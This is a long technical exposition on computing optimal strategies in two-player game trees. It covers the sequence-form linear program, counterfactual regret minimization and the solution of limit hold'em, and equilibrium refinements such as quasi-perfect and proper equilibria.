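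For a two-person zero-sum game tree with perfect recall, player 2's optimal strategies are exactly the weights y in optimal solutions of his linear program, and the program's minimum is the value of the game. The program has one variable for each of player 2's sequences, one for each of player 1's information sets, and the variable w₀. It has one inequality for each of player 1's sequences, one equation for each of player 2's information sets, and the equation y(∅) = 1. In the example, the program has nine variables and ten constraints besides y ≥ 0.

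The number of nonzero coefficients is also at most proportional to the size of the tree. The payoff matrix has at most one per leaf. E has a 1 for each sequence and a −1 for each information set, and F has the same structure. The example has 12 + 10 + 7 = 29 nonzero coefficients.

The size of the program is therefore linear in the size of the tree, but the time to solve it need not be. Known algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, so the total time is polynomial in the size of the tree, if that size includes the number of digits needed to write the payoffs and chance probabilities as fractions.

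Merging duplicate strategies in the normal form does not reduce its size nearly as much as using the sequence form does. Von Stengel, van den Elzen and Talman (2002), in *Computing normal form perfect equilibria for extensive two-person games*, tested games with N nodes in which the reduced normal form had on the order of 2^√N strategies, or about a billion for N = 900. The number of sequences never exceeds the number of nodes.

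Researchers still build on the linear program. In *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) modify it to improve a precomputed strategy while a game is in progress.

### What breaks without perfect recall

In the two-bit game, player 1 picks a bit, forgets it and picks another. The equation for her second choice should split the weight of the sequence that leads there. But two sequences lead there, because her first bit may have been 0 or 1. We could write a separate equation for each:

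x(00) + x(01) = x(0) and x(10) + x(11) = x(1).

These equations allow the weights x(00) = x(11) = 1/2 and x(01) = x(10) = 0. If we divide them to get behavior probabilities, player 1 must always pick 0 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which she cannot do because she doesn't remember her first bit. The linear program would give her a guarantee of 1/2, while the best behavior strategy guarantees only 1/4.

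A mixed strategy produces the weights in this game, but in some other games no strategy can. If we write separate equations for each sequence in the 3-SAT game, the player can set the same variable to true after some moves and to false after others. The program can then give a value of 1 even when no assignment satisfies the formula, because it solves a game in which the player remembers her earlier moves.

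### The algorithm of 1992

Koller and Megiddo's original algorithm used weights for only one player. Von Stengel explains that they described player 1's strategies by the equations Ex = e but still considered all the pure strategies of player 2. Their linear program maximizes a guarantee v and requires that player 1 get at least v against each of these pure strategies. It has few variables but can have exponentially many inequalities.

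In the example, player 2 has four pure strategies. If he plans p and s, the inequality is

v ≤ [2 + x(l) + 2x(c) + 4x(d)] + [2x(rL) + 3x(rR)] + [4x(c) + 6x(d)].

The first bracket is the same for all four strategies. The second changes to 4x(rL) − x(rR) if he plans q instead of p, and the third changes to 10x(c) + 3x(d) if he plans t instead of s. Combining these choices gives four inequalities, and each further information set of this kind would double the number.

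Later versions avoid this growth by giving each of player 2's information sets its own variable. Player 2 minimizes the whole sum by minimizing each bracket separately, so v₁ can stand for the smaller of the second bracket's two values and v₂ for the smaller of the third's. The number of inequalities is then the sum of the numbers of moves at the information sets, instead of their product, plus one inequality that adds up the parts. This doesn't help in the example, where four inequalities become five, but in Kuhn's poker with 13 cards it reduces 67 million inequalities to 53.

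Koller and Megiddo could still prove a polynomial time bound in 1992, because Khachiyan's ellipsoid method for linear programs works without a list of all the inequalities. The method keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in as many dimensions as there are variables, that contains the solutions. At each step it tests the center. If the center violates an inequality, the method discards the half of the ellipsoid on the wrong side and encloses the other half in a new, smaller ellipsoid.

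It only needs a way to find a violated inequality if there is one. For a proposed x and v, this means computing player 2's best reply to x. If player 1 gets less than v against this reply, the inequality for that reply is violated. Otherwise all the inequalities hold. Since player 2 has perfect recall, one backward pass through the tree finds the best reply, as in Wilson's algorithm from 1972.

The ellipsoid method is too slow in practice because each step makes little progress. In Kuhn's poker with 13 cards, player 1's strategy has 26 independent weights, and v adds another dimension. A step in 27 dimensions reduces the ellipsoid's volume by less than 2 percent. Gaining about one decimal digit requires shrinking the ellipsoid tenfold in every direction, which reduces its volume by a factor of 10²⁷ and takes more than 3,000 steps. Each step uses high-precision arithmetic and may require computing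 a new best reply. By contrast, the program with weights for both players is short enough to write down, so any standard solver can handle it.

The general approach is still useful when one player's strategies have no short description. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games* (2024) extends the ellipsoid method to a broad class of zero-sum games in which one side has exponentially many dimensions. The extended method needs only a subroutine that finds a good enough reply, which can be easier than finding the best one.

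### Who discovered the sequence form

The idea is thirty years older than Koller and Megiddo's paper. Romanovsky (1962), whose name Western papers usually spell Romanovskii, presented it in a three-page Soviet journal article, *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*. "Complete memory" means perfect recall. He reduced the game tree to a constrained matrix game, in which the players choose lists of numbers that satisfy linear equations, instead of probabilities that only have to add up to 1. Charnes had solved this type of game by linear programming in 1953.

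Romanovskii's construction is equivalent to the sequence form and leads to a linear program of the same size. Nobody could derive a polynomial time bound from it in 1962, because the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programs appeared in 1979. Elena Yanovskaya weakened the assumption of perfect recall in 1970. Von Stengel reports that English-speaking researchers overlooked both publications until the 1990s.

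Reinhard Selten defined the same strategy spaces in 1988 and used the fact that payoffs are linear in the weights, but he wasn't trying to compute strategies. Koller and Megiddo found the equations independently and in 1992 published the first polynomial-time algorithm for these games, apart from what follows from Romanovskii's result. Von Stengel's *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996) introduced the name "sequence form" and treated both players symmetrically, which removed the exponential list of inequalities.

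The three researchers had presented the symmetric program at a computer science conference in 1994. Their 1996 journal article, which directly follows von Stengel's in the same volume of *Games and Economic Behavior*, deals with games that are not zero-sum. Koller and Pfeffer used the linear program in Gala, a system that generates game trees from a description of the rules.

### Games that are not zero-sum

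If the players' interests are not completely opposed, the sequences and their equations stay the same, but the game needs a second payoff matrix B for player 2. The linear program no longer finds an equilibrium, because it makes player 2 minimize player 1's payoff. Player 2 wants to maximize his own payoff xᵀBy, even if this also benefits player 1.

An example from von Stengel has equilibria with different payoffs. Player 1 can end the game at once, which gives her 3 and player 2 4. If she continues, she chooses S or T and he chooses l or r, without seeing each other's choices. Their payoffs, hers first, are

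| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0, 1 | 6, 0 |
| T | 2, 0 | 5, 2 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 continues and then chooses S with probability 2/3, while player 2 chooses r with probability 2/3. Her expected payoff is 4 and his is 2/3. In other equilibria she ends the game at once, because he would choose l with probability at least 2/3 if she continued. These equilibria give her 3 and him 4. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria would have the same payoffs.

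To find an equilibrium, we can write down the best-reply conditions of both players. These are

Ex = e, Fy = f, Eᵀw ≥ Ay, Fᵀv ≥ Bᵀx, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0,

together with complementary slackness for both players. Every sequence must either have weight zero or satisfy its inequality with equality. This either-or condition cannot be part of a linear program. The result is a linear complementarity problem, whose size is still linear in the size of the tree.

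Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel solved this problem in 1996 with an algorithm by Carlton Lemke. Lemke's algorithm adds an extra variable that makes a starting solution easy to find, then exchanges variables step by step until the extra one reaches zero. They could not use the better-known Lemke–Howson algorithm because it starts by picking one pure strategy, which generally corresponds to several sequences.

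In 2002, von Stengel and colleagues developed a version that can start from any pair of strategies, and different starting points can lead to different equilibria. In experiments, it solved typical games with several hundred nodes in less than a minute, and the number of steps was about the same as the dimension of the matrix. However, some specially constructed games require exponentially many steps. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for finding an equilibrium of general two-player games, and *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) describes the problem as hard even for two players.

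With three or more players, the best-reply conditions contain products of several opponents' weights, so they are no longer linear even without complementary slackness. *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria* (2026) therefore follows a smooth curve from an easier problem to an equilibrium of the game. It still uses sequences to keep the number of variables small.

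The linear program also finds the highest expected payoff player 1 can guarantee herself in any two-player game with perfect recall, even if it isn't zero-sum. It uses her payoff matrix A and ignores her opponent's matrix B, because the worst case is an opponent who minimizes her payoff. In von Stengel's example, the most she can guarantee is 3, which she gets by ending the game at once.

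## Solving large games in practice

In 1995 Koller and Pfeffer solved versions of Kuhn's poker with trees of up to about 25,000 nodes. Even the largest linear program took less than ten seconds to solve, and generating the sequence form took most of the time. By 1997 they had solved trees of 140,000 nodes. In 2005 Gilpin and Sandholm solved Rhode Island hold'em, a poker game invented for research, whose tree has 3.1 billion nodes. Their program first merged situations that differ only in ways that cannot matter, such as which suit is which. Symmetries of this kind reduce the game to about four million information sets.

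Two-player limit Texas hold'em, the smallest form of poker that people play competitively, has about 3 × 10¹⁷ nodes. Koller and Pfeffer thought it unlikely that they could ever solve a game of that size completely. Other researchers solved it to within a tiny error in 2015, but without using a linear program.

### What limits the linear program

Memory usually runs out first. A linear programming solver has to store the payoff matrix, which can have an entry for every leaf, and many games have far more leaves than sequences. *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2020) studies the last betting round of several no-limit hold'em hands. In one of these endgames, the players have 95,220 sequences in total, and the matrix has 58.7 million nonzero entries. An algorithm that computes each payoff from the rules as needed has to store only a few numbers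 per sequence.

Solvers also need memory for their own calculations. The simplex method, which follows the edges of the permitted region, and interior-point methods, which cut through its middle, both solve a system of linear equations at every step. To do this they factor a matrix, which means writing it as a product of simpler ones. Many entries that are zero in the original matrix are nonzero in the factors, and storing them takes extra memory. Zhang and Sandholm's interior-point solver ran out of time or memory on every endgame when it was given the complete payoff matrices.

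They therefore compressed the matrix first. After the betting ends, the players compare hands. If there are n possible hands, ranked from worst to best, player 1 wins about half of the n² pairings, and each win needs an entry. But every hand in the top half beats every hand in the bottom half, so one new variable for player 1's total weight on top-half hands can replace those n²/4 entries with only n new ones. Repeating this within each half, and so on, reduces the number of entries for 1,024 hands from about 524,000 to 10,240.

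Their program finds such patterns in any payoff matrix, without knowing the rules of the game. Finding the best compression is NP-hard, so the program searches greedily. In the endgame with 58.7 million entries, it took 145 seconds to reduce them to 740,218. The simplex method then took 364 seconds and used 259 megabytes, compared with 2,904 seconds and 5.6 gigabytes without compression.

Compression does not help if even the list of sequences is too long to store. A game tree has a separate node for every history, so it records all past moves, as McMahan (2006) notes in *Robust Planning in Domains with Stochastic Outcomes, Adversaries, and Partial Observability*. Its size therefore grows exponentially with the length of the game. Limit hold'em has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets, and no-limit hold'em, in which players choose how much to bet, has about 10¹⁶¹.

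### Exploitability

For games this large, researchers look for approximate solutions and measure their quality by exploitability. The exploitability of a strategy is the difference between the value of the game and what the strategy earns against an opponent who plays the best response to it, so an optimal strategy has an exploitability of zero. In matching pennies, for example, showing heads three times out of four has an exploitability of 1/2.

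Nobody needs to know the value of the game to measure a pair of strategies. For strategies x and y, the two exploitabilities add up to

max over x′ of U(x′, y) − min over y′ of U(x, y′),

because the value cancels out. Zhang and Sandholm call this sum the Nash gap. Some researchers report half of it.

Each of the two terms requires a best response, which conventionally takes a pass through the whole tree. For a long time this was too slow for limit hold'em. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) introduced a faster method. In poker, both players see the bets and the shared cards, so a program can go through those once and evaluate all of a player's possible hands together. This reduces the work by a factor of about 1,326, the number of two-card hands.

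### Counterfactual regret minimization

A player's regret is how much more she would have earned per round by using the best single strategy in every past round, if her opponent had still played as he did. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007) introduced counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that keeps regret small by tracking a separate regret at each information set.

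CFR plays the game against itself many times. Both players start with behavior strategies that choose every move with equal probability. In each iteration, the algorithm computes a value v(h, c) for each move c at each information set h. This value is a sum over the nodes in h. The term for each node is the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves leading there, multiplied by the expected payoff of the player who moves at h if she makes the move c at that node and everyone then follows the current strategies.

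The player's own probability of reaching h is left out, which is why the value is called counterfactual: it treats her as if she had tried to get there. The regret for c in this iteration is

r(h, c) = v(h, c) − Σ β(b) v(h, b),

where the sum runs over all moves b at h and β(b) is her current probability of choosing b. The algorithm adds r(h, c) to a running total R(h, c). In the next iteration she chooses each move with a probability proportional to its total, with negative totals counted as zero. If no total is positive, she again chooses all moves with equal probability.

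Suppose player 1 holds the 2 in Kuhn's poker, has passed, and now faces a bet. Her totals so far are 0.30 for calling and 0.10 for folding, so she currently calls with probability 3/4. Player 2 always bets with the 3 and bluffs with the 1 with probability 1/5. Each deal has probability 1/6, so the node where he holds the 3 has weight 1/6 and the node where he holds the 1 has weight 1/30. Calling wins or loses 2, and folding loses 1. The values are

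- for calling: 1/30 × 2 − 1/6 × 2 = −8/30
- for folding: −(1/30 + 1/6) = −6/30
- for her current mix: 3/4 × (−8/30) + 1/4 × (−6/30) = −7.5/30

Her regret is −0.5/30 for calling and 1.5/30 for folding. Her totals become about 0.283 and 0.150, so next time she calls with probability 0.283/0.433, or about 65 percent instead of 75. If player 2 bluffed with probability 1/3, calling and folding would both be worth −4/18, and her totals would not change.

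### Why the averages approach an optimal pair

The current strategies need not converge to an equilibrium, because each player keeps adjusting to the other, but their averages do. Suppose that after T iterations player 1 has earned g per round on average and neither player's average regret exceeds ε. Then no fixed strategy x would have earned player 1 more than g + ε per round against the strategies player 2 used. Because payoffs are linear in realization weights, x would earn the same against the average of those strategies. So player 2's average strategy limits player 1 to at most g + ε, and by the same argument player 1's average strategy guarantees at least g − ε. The Nash gap of the two averages is therefore at most 2ε.

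CFR has to average realization weights across iterations. To do this with behavior strategies, it weights each iteration's action probabilities at an information set by the probability that the player's own moves led there in that iteration.

It remains to explain why small totals at the individual information sets keep the overall regret small. Compare a fixed strategy x with what player 1 did in one iteration. The extra payoff from x is a sum with one term for each information set. The term is the gain from choosing x's move there and then going back to her current strategy, multiplied by the probability that x's own earlier moves lead to the set. This probability is at most 1, so Zinkevich and colleagues could prove that her overall regret is no larger than the sum of her positive regrets at the information sets. They also showed that the update rule makes each of those shrink. After T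 iterations, the overall regret is at most

Δ · K · √m / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, K is the number of her information sets and m is the largest number of moves at any of them.

For three-card Kuhn poker, Δ = 4, K = 6 and m = 2, so the bound is about 34/√T. It falls to 0.01 after about 11.5 million iterations, and each further decimal digit takes a hundred times as many. The bound is very conservative. Under it, the number of iterations might have to grow with the square of the number of information sets, but in Zinkevich and colleagues' poker experiments it grew only linearly.

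Those experiments used a simplified limit hold'em that sorts similar hands into ten groups per betting round. The simplified game still had 1.65 × 10¹² states, a hundred times more than anyone had handled before. In each iteration the program drew the cards at random and visited only the 18,496 states consistent with them. Two billion iterations took less than two weeks on four processors. Within the simplified game, the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand, whereas a player who folds every hand loses 750 thousandths.

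### Forgetful players

The argument requires perfect recall at the step that multiplies each gain by the probability of the player's own earlier moves. A player who remembers her moves has made the same ones at every node of an information set, so one probability applies to the whole set. If she forgets them, the probability can differ between nodes, and the regrets at the information sets no longer bound the overall regret.

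CFR makes no progress in the two-bit game, in which player 1 picks a bit, forgets it, picks another, and wins if the two bits match each other but not player 2's guess. CFR starts with every choice uniformly random, and neither player can then gain by changing the choice at just one information set. All the regrets that CFR tracks are therefore zero, so the strategies never change. Player 1 wins a quarter of the time but would win half the time by always picking 00, so her overall regret stays at 1/4.

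### First-order methods

Another group of algorithms works directly on the polytope of realization weights, moving player 1's weights x in the direction that raises her worst-case payoff fastest. This direction is Ay, where y is player 2's best reply to x, so a step needs only products with the payoff matrix and no factoring. However, the best reply can jump from one plan to another when x changes slightly, and a method that follows the current direction then overshoots.

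Smoothing penalizes player 2 slightly for moving away from a central strategy, so his reply changes gradually instead of jumping when player 1's strategy changes. Player 1 can then take longer steps, and the algorithm lowers the penalty as it runs. Hoda and colleagues found penalties that suit game trees. Each penalty is a sum of one term per information set, weighted by the realization weight of the sequence leading to that set, so a single backward pass finds the smoothed reply.

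After T steps, the error of these methods shrinks in proportion to 1/T, compared with 1/√T for CFR. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of one thousandth takes a thousand steps instead of a million. For some variants, the number of steps grows only in proportion to the number of correct digits, although the constant depends on the game and can be enormous. General linear-programming solvers such as Google's PDLP now use first-order steps, which run well on graphics processors because they consist mostly of matrix products.

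Poker programmers had switched to specialized methods by the late 2000s. According to *A Unified View of Large-scale Zero-sum Equilibrium Computation*, the first competition programs used off-the-shelf linear programming packages, and CFR and one other technique replaced them because neither technique needs the game written out in full. First-order methods have a better error rate than CFR, but Zhang and Sandholm report that the newest forms of CFR are faster in practice.

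Linear programming was still competitive on games that fit in memory. On each of Zhang and Sandholm's thirteen test games, at least one linear programming solver beat a general-purpose version of CFR. For a 13-card version of Leduc poker, an interior-point solver took a quarter of a second and CFR took half an hour to reach a gap of 0.0001.

Zhang and Sandholm also ran a poker-specific version of CFR on eight last-round endgames, giving it as much time as compression and the simplex method took together. It left gaps of 2 to 8 ten-thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. The simplex method's gaps were less than a thousandth as large. The comparison somewhat favors the linear program, because they estimate that the CFR program could have been about 20 times faster on these endgames. On a larger endgame that starts one round earlier, CFR got closer to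 equilibrium than the interior-point method in the same time, with less than a tenth of the memory.

### The solution of limit hold'em

Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ resets any negative running total to zero after every iteration. In ordinary CFR, a move that has done badly for a long time builds up a large negative total. If the opponent then changes his play and the move becomes good, many iterations can pass before the player tries it again, whereas in CFR+ she tries it at once. CFR+ usually also updates the players in turn instead of simultaneously, and gives later iterations more weight in the average.

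In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (2015), Bowling, Burch and colleagues ran CFR+ on the complete game, without grouping different hands together. Symmetries between suits reduce the game's 3.19 × 10¹⁴ information sets to 1.38 × 10¹³. Storing the running totals and the strategy would have taken 262 terabytes even at four bytes per number. They rounded the numbers and compressed them about thirteenfold, which left 10.9 terabytes on the hard disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. They split the game into 110,565 parts according to the first-round betting and the first shared cards. Each computer loaded one part at a time, updated it and wrote it back.

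Each iteration took about an hour. After 1,579 iterations and 68.5 days, the exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The computation used the equivalent of one core running for 900 years.

"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" set a limit of one thousandth of a big blind per hand on how much a perfect opponent could win on average against the computed strategy. Someone who plays 200 hands an hour, twelve hours a day, for 70 years plays about 61 million hands. The standard deviation is about 5 big blinds per hand, so luck typically shifts the average result over that lifetime by about 0.6 thousandths of a big blind per hand. A perfect opponent who wins one thousandth per hand on average would therefore still have about a one-in-twenty chance of finishing behind, which is why the paper calls the game "essentially" solved.

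"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" proves that its final strategy is close to optimal by finding a best response to it and computing its exploitability. This proof is valid however the strategy was produced. CFR's general error bound grows with the number of information sets, and with trillions of them it would have been useless after 1,579 iterations. The paper used the current strategies instead of the average ones, because with CFR+ the current strategies had been observed to usually converge too. The best-response calculation also shows that the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand if both sides play optimally.

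### Faster solvers since then

Updating the players in turn often makes CFR ten to a hundred times faster, and nobody can fully explain why. A common guess is that alternation works like a forecast, because the second player to update already sees the first player's new strategy. *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested this by giving the same information to two algorithms. One added it permanently to the running totals, as alternation does, while the other used it as a forecast for a single round and then discarded it. On a family of games with two moves per player, the forecasting version ended with a gap 5 to 154 times as large. Seeing the opponent's latest strategy is therefore not enough to explain the speed-up.

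Other variants change how the totals evolve. Discounted CFR gives early iterations less weight because both players play badly at first. Predictive versions add a forecast of the next regret before choosing a strategy. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves for the first time that a form of CFR can have constant regret. The total regret never exceeds a fixed limit, so the average regret shrinks in proportion to 1/T, as with smoothing. The proof covers games that have an equilibrium in which the players' strategies leave every decision point reachable.

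The largest recent gains come from better programming. CFR has run poorly on graphics processors because each iteration consists of millions of tiny steps, and starting a step takes longer than the arithmetic. But the operations stay the same from one iteration to the next, and only the numbers change. *GPU-CFR* (Li and Huang, 2026) describes a program that goes through the tree once, lays it out in flat lists and records the sequence of operations, which the graphics processor then replays. On eight games, it ran 30 to 80 times faster than the best earlier program for graphics processors. On the four largest, it was 14 to 258 times faster than one of the fastest open-source programs for ordinary processors. Each iteration took 0.4 milliseconds on an endgame of no-limit hold'em with 83,040 information sets.

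Memory still limits this program, however fast it runs. It needs about 570 bytes per node, so limit hold'em would take about 180 million terabytes. The 2015 computation could handle that game because it stored numbers for information sets rather than individual nodes.

### Solved games and well-played games

In January 2017 the program Libratus beat four top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em. Nobody has computed how far its strategy is from optimal, because computing a best response would involve some 10¹⁶¹ information sets. Programs for such games first solve a simplified version and then calculate more precisely during play. The remaining part of the tree is often still too large, so the program stops at some depth and uses a neural network to estimate the values there, as *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) describes. CFR's guarantee then applies to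 a game with estimated payoffs, and errors in the estimates carry over to the strategy.

Winning matches is weak evidence of low exploitability. Zinkevich and colleagues played their best program against PsOpti4, then a strong limit hold'em program, and won by 55 thousandths of a small bet per hand. A strategy designed to beat PsOpti4 won by 175 thousandths, more than three times as much. A program can even do better in matches than another program while being more exploitable. The University of Alberta's 2009 competition program lost less to the 2015 solution than its predecessors did, but it was more exploitable than they were.

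Match results are also noisy. After 100,000 hands of limit hold'em, the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 0.031 big blinds to either side of the average result, which is more than thirty times the exploitability computed for the 2015 solution by best response.

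## Optimal strategies that play badly after a mistake

A strategy with zero exploitability can still contain foolish moves. Koller and Pfeffer noticed this in the strategies that Gala computed, and *Computing a quasi-perfect equilibrium of a two-player game* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) quotes their example. Player 1 is guaranteed to win $1. If her opponent then blunders and she could win $10,000 at once, an optimal strategy may still play for the $1. The definition of optimality allows this because it only requires her to secure the value of the game. Optimality in this sense is a poor standard for a program that plays against people, or for a debater whose opponent has just made a mistake.

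### A gift before the guess

*Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) illustrates the problem with a game called Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning. Player 2 hides a penny, heads or tails up, and player 1 wins it if she guesses which side is up. Before she guesses, player 2 may openly give her a second penny as a present.

Player 1 has two information sets, one after a gift and one after no gift. Let n be her probability of guessing heads when there is no gift, and g her probability of guessing heads after a gift. Her expected payoffs are

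| Hidden penny | No gift | Gift |
|---|---|---|
| heads | n | 1 + g |
| tails | 1 − n | 2 − g |

Player 2 always loses at least a penny if he gives the gift. He can limit his expected loss to half a penny by hiding the coin at random and giving no gift, so he does best never to give one. Player 1 then secures the value of the game, 1/2, by choosing n = 1/2. In her linear program, the inequalities for the gift hold strictly for every g between 0 and 1, so any such g belongs to an optimal strategy.

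The solver in Gambit, a software package for game theory, returned g = 1, so player 1 always guesses heads after a gift. If player 2 hides the penny tails up and gives her the gift, she ends up with one penny. She would have expected one and a half if she had tossed a coin to choose her guess. Both amounts are above 1/2, so always guessing heads after a gift doesn't lower her guarantee for the whole game. But player 2 gives away a whole penny and ends up only half a penny worse off, because player 2 saves the other half by exploiting player 1's predictable guess.

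### Sequential, quasi-perfect and proper equilibrium

A refinement of Nash equilibrium is a stricter definition that excludes some equilibria as unreasonable. In a zero-sum game, the strategies that remain are still optimal.

In a sequential equilibrium, which Kreps and Wilson defined in 1982, each player has a belief at every information set about which node she is at, and every move is the best one given that belief. The requirement on moves is called sequential rationality, and it applies even at information sets that equilibrium play never reaches. The beliefs must be limits of those that arise when both players make every move with positive probability.

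Miltersen and Sørensen, in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*, describe a game called Guess-the-Ace. A dealer shuffles 52 cards. Player 1 can end the game, or offer player 2 $1,000 for saying correctly whether the top card is the ace of spades. She should end the game, so any planned answer is optimal for player 2, because he never has to give it. In the solution Gambit computed, he answers yes if she makes the offer by mistake, which is correct with probability 1/52. In a sequential equilibrium, he must believe that the ace of spades is on top with probability 1/52, so he answers no.

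Sequential equilibrium does not rule out bad play in the gift example. Player 1 did not expect a gift, so the definition lets her believe that heads and tails are equally likely after she receives one. Under that belief, always guessing heads is as good as any other way of guessing.

In van Damme's quasi-perfect equilibrium, each player chooses moves that are also best if her opponent may make rare mistakes later, but she ignores the possibility of her own mistakes. The test case is Kuhn's poker with an extra option to raise a bet by another dollar. When player 1 holds the highest card and passes, and player 2 bets, Gambit's strategy for player 1 only calls. A sensible opponent would fold if she raised, so raising and calling earn the same, and a sequential equilibrium allows either. A quasi-perfect equilibrium requires her to raise, because he might call by mistake. Player 2 bluffs with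 the lowest card a third of the time in optimal play, so foolish moves can occur even at information sets that optimal play reaches.

The bad guess after the gift also passes this test, because Player 2 has no later move at which to make a mistake, and if he is equally likely to have given the gift after heads and after tails, both guesses are equally good.

In a proper equilibrium, which Myerson introduced in 1978, players make mistakes that lose more much less often than mistakes that lose less. If one pure strategy earns a player less than another, its probability is at most ε times that of the other, and the equilibrium is the limit as ε goes to zero. This fixes the problem in the gift example. Suppose player 1 guesses heads more often than tails after a gift. Then player 2 loses more by giving the gift when he has hidden heads, so he makes that mistake far less often. After a gift, the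 hidden side is therefore almost certainly tails, and player 1 should guess tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument rules out a bias toward tails, so g = 1/2.

### Forcing small mistakes

To compute a quasi-perfect equilibrium, Miltersen and Sørensen change the game so that no player can avoid mistakes completely. Every sequence of k moves must have a realization weight of at least εᵏ. Player 1's linear program becomes

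maximize fᵀv + l(ε)ᵀu, subject to Fᵀv + u ≤ Aᵀx, Ex = e, x ≥ k(ε) and u ≥ 0,

where k(ε) and l(ε) list the smallest weights that player 1 and player 2 may use. With ε = 0 this is the ordinary program for the sequence form. The new variables u measure how much each of player 2's sequences costs him compared with his best alternative. Since he has to play even his bad sequences occasionally, player 1 collects these costs, multiplied by their small weights. The program now has a reason to punish mistakes.

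In Guess-the-Ace, player 1 must make the offer with probability at least ε. Player 2 then earns about $981ε by answering no and $19ε by answering yes, so the two answers no longer have equal value in the program. In the gift example, player 2 must give the gift with weight ε² after heads and ε² after tails. These contribute ε²(1 + g) + ε²(2 − g) = 3ε² to player 1's payoff. Because g cancels, her guess has no effect on the payoff in the perturbed program, just as in the original.

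The simplex method can solve the program without a numerical value for ε. Some of the numbers it works with become polynomials in ε, and it compares them by their coefficients at the lowest power where they differ. For example, 3ε − 100ε² is larger than 2ε + 100ε² for every sufficiently small ε. The resulting realization weights are polynomials too, and dividing them gives the behavior probabilities.

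The division has to come before the limit as ε goes to zero. If the weight of a sequence is ε and the weight after one more move is ε − ε², both weights go to zero, but dividing the second by the first gives the move a probability of 1 − ε, which approaches 1. The method therefore specifies a move at every information set, including those the player's own strategy avoids, where the ordinary weights give 0/0.

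The simplex method can take exponentially many steps, so this does not prove a polynomial time bound. For the proof, Miltersen and Sørensen replace ε with a specific number,

ε* = ½ · n⁻ⁿ⁻¹ · V⁻²ⁿ⁻¹,

where n is the number of equations and V the largest coefficient. A solution of a linear program is determined by its basis, the set of variables that may differ from zero. Whether a basis is optimal depends on the signs of certain polynomials in ε, and ε* is so small that none of these signs changes between it and zero. A basis that is optimal at ε* is thus optimal for every smaller ε. The number ε* has polynomially many digits, so a polynomial-time solver can find the basis. The argument needs a zero-sum game because otherwise the perturbed problem is a linear complementarity problem instead of a linear program.

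ε* is too small to use in practice. With 1,000 equations and coefficients up to 10, it has about 5,000 zeros after the decimal point. In *Practical exact algorithm for trembling-hand equilibrium refinements in games*, Farina, Gatti and Sandholm start with a much larger ε and test whether the basis they find stays optimal as ε shrinks to zero. If it doesn't, they halve ε and try again. Their program solved card games with tens of thousands of nodes in a few minutes. These games were up to 10,000 times larger than earlier refinement methods could handle.

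### Computing proper equilibria

Miltersen and Sørensen fix the gift example by solving a series of linear programs, because one perturbed program is not enough. The first finds the value of the game. The next identifies player 2's mistakes, the moves that can lose him something when player 1 plays optimally. A third finds, among player 1's optimal strategies, one that maximizes the smallest loss from any of these mistakes. With n = 1/2, player 2 loses 1/2 + g by giving the gift after heads and 3/2 − g by giving it after tails. The smaller loss is largest at g = 1/2, where both losses equal 1, the penny he gives away.

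If player 1 can still make other moves reduce player 2's payoff, the procedure continues with those moves. It needs at most as many rounds as player 2 has moves in the tree, and no program is larger than the tree, so it runs in polynomial time.

Proper strategies may randomize even in games of perfect information. Suppose player 1 chooses up or down, and player 2 can then limit her payoff to 0 either way. If he makes a mistake, she wins 1 after up and 2 after down. If she always chose down, player 2 would only have to train himself to avoid one mistake. The proper strategy chooses up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3, so that either mistake gives her an average of 2/3. In tic-tac-toe, a proper strategy opens in the center with probability only 1/13.

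This method works only for zero-sum games. For other games, the usual approach ranks all of a player's pure strategies by payoff, but a game tree can have exponentially many. In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) rank sequences instead. If the best plan that includes one sequence earns less than the best plan that includes another, the first sequence may have at most ε times the weight of the second. They use this ranking to prove that finding a proper equilibrium of a game tree is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium, up to polynomial factors. Their approach also gives a second polynomial-time algorithm for zero-sum games.

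The definitions so far compare mistakes across the whole game. An extensive-form proper equilibrium ranks moves only within each information set and holds everything else fixed, including the player's own later behavior. Farina and colleagues had noted that nobody knew whether such equilibria can be found efficiently. In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Ganzfried (2026) showed that they can be for zero-sum games. ChatGPT played a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof.

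If a player has three moves at an information set and no two are equally good, the algorithm makes her choose them with probabilities proportional to 1, ε and ε², from best to worst. There are m! possible rankings of m moves, but m² additional variables can describe all of them and their mixtures. Much as in the proof for quasi-perfect equilibria, the algorithm then finds a basis that works for every sufficiently small ε, divides the weights and takes the limit. Ganzfried proves that this takes polynomial time but leaves an efficient implementation to future work.

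Extensive-form proper equilibrium requires a player to account for her own possible future mistakes. Suppose she can take a payoff of 1 immediately, or continue and then choose between 1 and 0. She must take the 1 immediately, because if she continues she might choose 0 by mistake. The older definition also allows her to continue.

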